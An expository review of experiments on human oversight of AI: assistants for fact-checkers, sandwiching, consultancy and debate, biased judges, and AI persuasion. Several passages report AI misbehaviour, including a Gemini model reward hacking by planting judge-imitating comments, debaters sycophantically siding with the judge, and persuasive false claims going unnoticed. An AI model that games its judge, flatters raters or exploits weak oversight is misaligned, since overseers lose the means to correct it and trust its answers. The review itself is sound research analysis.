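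A more recent experiment seems to point the other way. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents that they could open. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and adding a written explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand. But every participant saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have made fewer mistakes without that information. Participants could also answer that a claim needed more research, an option that the Google DeepMind study discouraged.

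Showing verdicts can work well when the AI is usually right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. For each legal requirement, students with the assistant saw a verdict, an explanation and quotations from the case files. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it and worked about a quarter faster. They also scored higher than the assistant alone on six of seven requirements, though these differences were not statistically significant. The assistant was right 87–98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so students gained more by following it than they lost through some over-reliance.

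### Practised raters gained nothing from the evidence

The 91.3% result came from a separate round. The ten groups had produced too few ratings per sentence for majority votes, so Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotations with 264 raters. This time, people from any earlier round could take part. On the 280 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority was right 84.5% of the time, which raised the accuracy of the combination from 89.3% to 91.3%.

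The 89.3% came from the first round, when the raters had less experience. The two-point difference therefore combines the effects of evidence and practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

The majority votes also suggest that raters shared many of their errors. If five people are each right 67.3% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 80% of the time. The unassisted majority in the first round was right only 71.3% of the time, so many raters must have been wrong about the same sentences. With the evidence, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority of five independent raters with that accuracy would be right about 90% of the time, and the actual majority reached 84.5%. The gap is smaller than in the first round, as we would expect if the evidence corrected some shared mistakes. But the figures come from different rounds, so practice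 could also explain the change.

In a later wave, the researchers made a fairer comparison by running four conditions at the same time on all 1,918 sentences, with an average of 471 raters per condition. Unassisted raters scored 82.7% individually, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly above what less experienced raters had scored with quotations.

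Quotations did not significantly change these raters' accuracy, but the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. Dividing the work still helped. The combination scored 90.3% with unassisted raters, 90.5% with raters who saw quotations and 88.9% with raters who saw the full output, so the quotations added only 0.2 points.

Practice may have taught raters to find good evidence themselves, so the AI no longer prevented many mistakes. The study compares averages from different rounds, not the same people before and after, so the result may also reflect better raters being more likely to come back. Either way, an assistant that helps new raters may be useless or harmful to experienced ones, so a developer would have to keep testing it.

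### A small advantage that may not last

The study covers one task and used crowd workers as raters. Experts might find more of the AI's mistakes, or gain less from its help. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences. But the improvement didn't depend much on the exact threshold, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone.

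The correct labels are a more serious problem, because they also came from people. The fact-checkers had special training, and Jain and colleagues found the labels they checked very accurate. But if the fact-checkers and the crowd workers shared a mistaken belief, the crowd workers' wrong answer would be scored as right and the AI's right answer as wrong. The first-round majority matched the labels on about 30 more of the 280 sentences than the AI did. Correcting one such label would take a point from the majority and give one to the AI, so about 15 of these errors would account for the whole lead. There is no evidence that so many exist, but comparing one group of people with another can't rule it out.

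Human help also adds less as the AI improves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, tested over 420 crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, facts, long texts and detecting deception. The researchers left out one set of factual questions because the AI already got 98.3% of them right. On test questions from the other eight sources, the AI scored 68.9% and the raters' majority answer scored 49.9%. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was too small to distinguish from chance.

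People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect method of choosing between them would therefore have reached about 78% accuracy, but confidence was a poor guide to which questions to send to people. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This failure matters because developers most need human judgement when they can't trust the AI.

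Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI had low confidence. One was to show raters the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, which raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Raters gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching the AI's mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the others.

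The other method split each question into smaller ones and sent people the ones the AI was unsure about. It improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not improve it on detecting deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether a speaker was behaving suspiciously.

Despite these results, people may still have something to contribute. Many of the questions required expert knowledge that crowd workers lack, and people and the AI picked up different warning signs of deception. A better way of choosing which cases to show people could make more use of those differences.

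A set of real quotations can still mislead if it leaves out evidence that points the other way, and the fact-checking study did not test for this. The study's AI had learned from honest fact-checks, and an automatic check ensured that its quotations were real. Raters could compare the quotations with the search results, but the AI had chosen the searches too. If developers trained such an assistant on raters' approval, it could learn to select evidence that makes a wrong verdict look right, much as the models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to argue for wrong answers.

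## Checking an AI's answer with the AI's own guidance

An AI can also suggest what people should look up and leave the research to them. A model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to identify which facts would settle the question, so its suggestions might help people find its mistakes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea after re-examining an earlier study that had made it look fairly easy to supervise a more knowledgeable model.

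### A person and a model against either alone

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable Anthropic model. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model should be more capable than the people who supervise it but less capable than experts. One task used exam questions from many subjects. The other gave people up to five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words.

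| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who, without help, had scored far above the model (84% and 89%) and so couldn't stand in for a less knowledgeable supervisor. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, which gave participants feedback on their strategies that a real supervisor wouldn't get.

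Participants said they had asked the model for facts before asking for an answer, and had restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues suspected that part of the gain on the exam questions came from a simpler strategy, in which participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers on the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others would score about 57%, like the participants working alone. If she copies the model instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, she scores about 75.6%. That is almost exactly what the assisted participants scored, even though she catches none of the model's mistakes on the questions she couldn't answer herself. But the model was probably less accurate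 on the questions that people found hard. If so, copying would raise scores by less, and cross-examination or something else must explain part of the gain.

The transcripts fit the simpler account. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent none. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports a wider gap of 3.6 against 5.8 messages in a replication with a stronger model. But hard questions could lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so the transcripts don't show that questioning the model was useless.

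Conversation length did not predict accuracy on the stories, where participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. Someone can make this check without knowing the answer, so the reanalysis casts less doubt on the story results.

Copying the model on unfamiliar questions also helps less as the model improves. Suppose a person answers a share k of the questions herself, and on those questions she is right with probability c and the model with probability m. Then

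gain over the model alone = k(c − m)

Suppose a person answers the 43% of questions she thinks she knows and uses the model's answers for the rest. If she is right on all the questions she thinks she knows, she scores 18 percentage points higher than the model alone when the model is 57% accurate, 4 points higher when it is 90% accurate, and 0.4 points higher when it is 99% accurate. If she is right on only 95% of them, she does worse than the model once its accuracy exceeds 95%.

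### Questions that few people can answer alone

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that people would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each and had them chat with a version of GPT-3.5, using the cross-examination tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, and the participants knew it was usually right.

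Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 69% afterwards, which was significantly below the model alone. Others who also saw the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the 69% or from the model alone.

Cross-examination sometimes worked. Across both groups, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, Recchia and colleagues found that participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. But the overall score of 71% implies that participants also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so they lost more right answers than they gained.

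The arguments for both sides made people less willing to follow the model. These arguments helped significantly when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. But these participants' probability estimates were somewhat less accurate overall, probably because they had less confidence in a model that was right three times out of four.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

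For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave them far more time. Each person answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, participants

1. estimated how likely each option was to be right
2. read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right
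3. gave a new estimate
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI
5. gave a final estimate.

In step 2, half the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, each marked high, medium or low priority. For a question about how to translate "cry" into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs, *klaku* and *krixa*.

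| What participants had | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web search | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, plus GPT-4's guidance | 73% | 6 points |
| Web search only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants could have skipped some 16 hours of research, copied all its answers, and scored slightly higher than either main group. The estimated effect of guidance ranges from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 1, so the experiment probably didn't miss a large benefit.

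The guidance significantly lowered scores among the first 67 participants, from 74% to 72%. It did not significantly lower scores among the other 39, who had different instructions and earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. This comparison was exploratory, and the second group was small, so it's unclear whether the bonus made the difference.

Ten people, added late to the study, worked without AI. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. In the group without guidance, scores varied by less than the roughly 6 points expected from luck alone if all the questions were equally hard. This suggests that many participants went wrong on the same questions, and a majority vote would not correct such errors. Recchia and colleagues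 tried to pass on the best researchers' skill by training GPT-4o on records of how two of them worked, but it did no better than when simply asked for the answer.

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more when it was right, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

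Accounts from three participants who became more confident in a wrong answer help explain this. One found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another worked through the suggested questions to see whether the results agreed with GPT-4's answer, and they did. The third couldn't follow the legal material and sided with GPT-4 because it was usually right.

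Finding no contradiction is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose someone is 75% confident in an answer, and her search has a 20% chance of exposing it if it is wrong and never discredits a right one. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise only slightly:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79%

If she believes that her search would expose 80% of wrong answers, it rises to 94%.

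This also helps to separate bias from reasonable trust. A reasonable person will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but her average confidence in wrong answers cannot rise if she judges her evidence correctly. In the example, it falls from 75% to 63%, because one search in five exposes the error and takes her confidence to zero. If her search would expose only 10% of wrong answers but she believes it would expose 80%, her average confidence in wrong answers rises to 84%. The participants' confidence also rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to what they found or failed to find. Some of the increase could instead have come from participants taking GPT-4's good record into account only in their final estimates.

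The guidance was probably too weak to make their searches more revealing. For each of GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six suggested questions would be likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every set had at least one such question, but on average only 39% of the questions qualified, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Many would also have taken a long time to research. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the guidance, so anything missing from an answer could also be missing from its guidance. With guidance, people moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as they did without it, and less towards its right ones.

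Programmers can make a similar mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made an automatic check fail, but when the code passed the checks, they often missed the defect and were still highly confident. Some had run only generic tests, which could not have revealed the defect.

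The experiment with guidance has several limits. It used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a newer model would probably suggest better research questions, though its remaining mistakes might be harder to find. The experiment's evidence about wrong answers comes from only 12 questions. Most participants were not experts. They also had to choose between two options, whereas a rater reading a long answer can reject it for a single flaw.

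### Bias and reasonable deference

People who accept an AI's wrong answer aren't necessarily biased. If someone would be right 55% of the time alone, knows that the AI is right 75% of the time, and has no other information, she does best by copying it, even though she will then repeat all its mistakes. Warning her about bias wouldn't help, because she needs better evidence about which answers are wrong.

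Automation bias is a tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is more general, because the belief people favour can come from anywhere, including a textbook or their own first guess. A rater with automation bias might not search at all, while one with confirmation bias might search for 20 minutes and count everything that fits the answer as support.

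Recchia and colleagues attribute their results to confirmation bias. The rise in confidence after research fits that explanation, but every answer in the experiment came from an AI, so the results can't rule out automation bias. Researchers could separate the two by presenting some of the same answers as the work of a person with an equally good record.

If raters trust machines too much, a developer might help by showing them examples of the AI's mistakes. If they favour whichever answer they saw first, she could hide the AI's answer until they have finished their research, or make them consider the case for the other option, which psychologists have found can reduce confirmation bias. Hiding the answer may not be enough, because raters who can guess it may still favour it.

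### Most human–AI teams do worse than their better half

The results on law, surgery and Lojban fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
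|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but the better of the two working alone would have done better still. In one of the experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%, much like the results of Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment. When the same researchers tested bird identification, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, AI help works least well on tasks that the model does better than its supervisors, which are the tasks where scalable oversight most needs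 it.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Human-AI teams lost more on decisions between fixed options, the kind most raters make, than on tasks such as writing. In almost all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, and their results were positive on average but too few to be conclusive.

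Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots, but newer evidence mostly agrees. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents keep up to date, covers more recent studies, almost none of them in the earlier set. It also found that human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is an exception. It found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and that they improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The paper attributes such gains to asking good questions, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree.

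### A harder baseline

These results raise the standard for any method of helping raters. Experiments often compare a new method with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer assigned by the researchers. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the AI scores 50%, and a method can look good just by making judges less trusting. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it thinks is right, as GPT-4 did for both groups in the main experiment. A judge who always believes it is as accurate as the AI. To do better than that, a method has to help people work out when the AI is wrong.

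Open consultancy, in which an AI consultant chooses an answer and argues for it to a judge, is a poor source of training data. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found that the consultant convinced them equally often whether it was right or wrong. Training on such verdicts could reinforce the consultant's existing errors. When a second AI argued against the consultant's choice, the judges caught many more wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer right ones.

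*Open consultancy*, the 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger that introduced the method, proposes training the AI to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Recchia and colleagues' experiments used GPT-4 without this training. The training might help the model explain right answers better, but Wen and colleagues' results suggest it could also make wrong answers harder to catch.

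When Recchia and colleagues published their results, they knew of no method that had beaten even the weaker version in tests with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Experiments on debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers, have not settled the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) both report that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but in both studies the researchers assigned the consultant's answer. The closest result may be from Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. On sentences the AI was unsure about, raters scored higher when they saw only its evidence than when they also saw its reasoning and verdict.

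## Two AIs arguing before a judge with mistaken beliefs

GPT-4's guidance for checking its answers could have the same gaps as the answers. In a debate, a second AI earns its reward by finding what the first one got wrong or left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AIs this way in 2018, with the reward going to whichever AI the judge picks as the winner.

A year later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked how debate would affect a judge's biases. They hoped that when both sides argue as well as possible, the most convincing answer will be true and useful, because an opponent can expose any appeal to the judge's prejudice. In one of their examples, researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés, and otherwise identical ones got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. If an AI argued against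 a candidate because of the name, it might look obviously racist once its opponent pointed this out, and at least some judges would change their minds.

This works only if the judge is willing to change her mind when she sees her bias. A judge with strong confirmation bias might accept misleading sources and reject any explanation of what is wrong with them, so the AIs would learn to mislead her. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens those of judges below it. They called this an intuition and added that the threshold could differ widely between questions. In a 2018 talk, Askell described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness".

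A simplified version of the argument shows where the threshold would lie:

odds that the judge picks the true answer = e^(t − b)

Here t is the advantage that truth has under cross-examination, and b is the strength of the judge's bias towards the false answer. The debaters are equally persuasive, so their skill cancels out and doesn't appear in the formula. When a single AI argues for an answer, its skill also affects the verdict because no opponent offsets it. In a debate with t = 1 and b = 0.5, the judge picks the true answer 62% of the time, and training on many such verdicts pushes the model towards true answers. If b = 1.5, she picks it 38% of the time, and training pushes the model just as hard towards false answers.

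Irving and Askell thought that only experiments on people could show which side of the threshold human judges are on. They also warned that honest debaters might win only because the liars hadn't had enough practice. In an informal trial on theoretical computer science, even the lay judge who was present for the debate believed the lying expert. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realized this. In a second trial, letting a judge ask questions fixed the problem.

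### Early experiments hid the evidence from the judge

Results up to 2024 were mixed, according to a review by Carro and colleagues. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a story. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results when the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. In Khan's study, non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The stories ran to 5,000–8,000 words, and debaters could show the judge certified quotations, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Debate could therefore help just by giving the judge missing evidence. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone.

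### Judges with opposite views of COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Each judge assessed several claims about the disease, drawn from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts, and in another 448, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned verdict. The judges could ask questions, and the AIs had relevant sources to cite.

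| Judges and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all debates and 22.9% of all consultancies. Among sessions they began with a right answer, the shares were about 13% and 36%. They went from wrong to right in about 15% of all sessions under both procedures, so debate's whole advantage for these judges was that they abandoned right answers less often.

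For sceptical judges, debate's lead over consultancy was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and they switched answers in a similar pattern under both procedures. They seem to have trusted the single AI less than mainstream judges did. According to the paper's breakdown, sceptical judges finally agreed with the consultant in about 67% of sessions, compared with 78% for mainstream judges. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, sceptical judges kept that answer 61% of the time and mainstream judges 39%.

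Mainstream judges' trust would have hurt them less in open consultancy, so some of debate's advantage comes from the choice of baseline. The evidence that debate helps one group more than the other is also weak. The difference was not significant (p = 0.13) when Rahman and colleagues accounted for each person judging several claims.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, though they remained overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25.

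The experiment is weaker evidence about mistaken beliefs than its design suggests, because the two groups started with almost the same accuracy. One claim, which is true, was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Believing that masks work doesn't help a judge recognize that this claim is true, and might even make her doubt it.

### Questions on which a false belief misleads

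In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote questions that people with a false belief would tend to get wrong. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. The false statement in every pair fits a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably accept that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In fact, it banned such flights.

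Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each AI had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, so the main comparisons involve fewer than 100 people each.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
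| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, people with a true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, people with a false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The improvement after debate was still significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer, and four switched from right to wrong. Still, 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing, and with 92 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%.

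The debate group also happened to start ten points behind the consultancy group. A gap as large as the one between their final scores would arise by chance about one time in four. The groups differed more clearly in how many people gave up a right answer, and the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment showed the same pattern.

| Study and procedure | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
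|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Ten topics, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Ten topics, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

(The shares are calculated from the two papers' figures. Each column counts only the judges who began with that kind of answer.)

A single AI corrected judges' wrong answers about as often as a debate did, but it also talked many more judges out of right answers. In these experiments, adding a second AI to argue the other side mainly helped by keeping judges from being persuaded into errors.

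For training, the size of the remaining bias matters more than the average score. After the debate, people with a false general belief still chose the false statement more than half the time. A reward model trained only on these people's first answers would favour the false statement by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Training it only on their answers after the debate would reduce this to about 0.22, which would still push a model towards the false statement, though much less strongly.

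Carro and colleagues kept the two groups roughly equal in size, but real raters might not divide so evenly. On their figures, raters' first answers favour the truth only if fewer than about 28% of raters hold the false belief. After the debate, that limit rises to about 78%. Both limits are rough because they rest on groups of 45 and 47 people, and the improvement was not statistically significant in either group alone. But they show how debate could make the training signal favour the truth even when many judges are still wrong afterwards.

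The evidence that the debate helped people answer other questions is weak. After the debate, one group answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% got it right. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, since this score is close to that of people who answered the debated question. However, 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points.

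Two features of the design may have helped the honest side. The researchers told debaters to argue consistently with the general belief behind their statement, so the false side had to defend sweeping claims, such as that supersonic airliners had never worked. An AI free to choose its claims could have told a smaller lie. The debaters also had no special training in winning debates, the weakness that Irving and Askell warned about. Separately, the researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them.

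### Several judges instead of one

Irving and Askell suggested using teams of judges if individuals were not good enough. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining existing answers into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave confident judges more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

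The results of the two voting methods differ by only two groups out of 72, which is little reason to prefer weighting by confidence. Voting helped about as much as we would expect from cancelling random errors. Individuals in the three conditions that supplied the votes were right about 59% of the time after a debate, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time.

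Voting did not cancel out errors that most of a group shared. A group's weighted vote after the debate was right 86% of the time when most members held the true general belief, and 44% of the time when most held the false one.

Group discussion didn't help either. In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed their answers in small groups. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Confidence was a more useful guide to accuracy before the discussion. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75. A developer could give the less confident verdicts less weight, but she would lose information from many of the people she had paid.

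### When the judge is an AI

Askell estimated in 2018 that teaching an AI human values might take millions or tens of millions of short interactions with people. AI judges would make that many verdicts practical, but debate doesn't reliably make them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

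The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. When the assigned belief was false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The judges were told to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled those instructions.

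Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in groups of seven that mixed different models and personas. It is unclear from the study whether the models or the personas made the difference.

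Rahman and colleagues got more encouraging results with personas. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after debate, about the same as people did. When it took on the background and beliefs of one of the human judges, and the debaters knew this, it got 78.5% right. It's unclear why the personas helped so much more than similar instructions did in Carro and colleagues' study.

The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that debate helps only when the debaters can tell the judge something it doesn't know. Elasky and colleagues, whom both recent studies of AI judges cite, found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 may have known nearly as much about these topics as the debaters, while Gemma may be too weak to follow the arguments.

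### Persuasion without an opponent

AI systems are already more persuasive than the best human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people try to change strangers' views on British policy in text conversations. The people included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

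The AI seems to have won by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

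This is evidence against consultancy, because nobody challenged the AI's claims. It doesn't refute the case for debate, where an equally persuasive opponent can challenge them. But if judges can't spot false claims themselves, debate favors the truth only when the opponent exposes those claims, and no opponent can rebut 37 of them in 100 words. The short turns in Carro and colleagues' experiment may therefore have made debate look better than it would without a word limit.

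The persuasion study is an imperfect guide to ratings. Most of its questions were about political opinions, which have no correct answer, and the effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. Fading would not protect a reward model, though, because raters judge right after reading the argument.

A model that can choose which side to argue may choose the one the judge favors. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four models 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, along with a description of a judge likely to disagree with the models. The models tended to be sycophantic, picking the judge's presumed side over the one they had consistently supported before.

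The same experiment offers some support for Irving and Askell's hope. Models won more often when they argued for the view they already held, which suggests that arguing against one's own belief is a handicap. But the judge was another AI that the researchers had told to be objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether flattering a biased judge would have worked. When debaters spoke in turn, the second had a significant advantage, since nobody could answer the last argument.

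### What training does to the debaters

The original proposal was to train AIs by debate, and during training they can learn a judge's weaknesses. An earlier attempt failed to make judges significantly more accurate, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael succeeded by having a model practise against itself (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Their debaters argued about stories and had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

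*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate also improves a model's own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge replaces the human raters, and reward hacking means exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. The team at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

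In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was right. The model's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique before the vote and received 1 − r, so it gained whatever the first one lost. Both copies learned from every round, but the judge stayed the same.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
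|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. That gain is only two points, but more importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it declined as the reward kept rising. A developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so she would benefit from a method that doesn't lose accuracy if she trains for too long.

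Without an opponent, the model had learned a crude trick, adding comments to its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate version, such tricks didn't become common, although the model still skipped steps and sometimes wrote that a problem was flawed.

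However, the critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it almost always objected, because it got no reward for agreeing. Some objections were to real gaps in the solution, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

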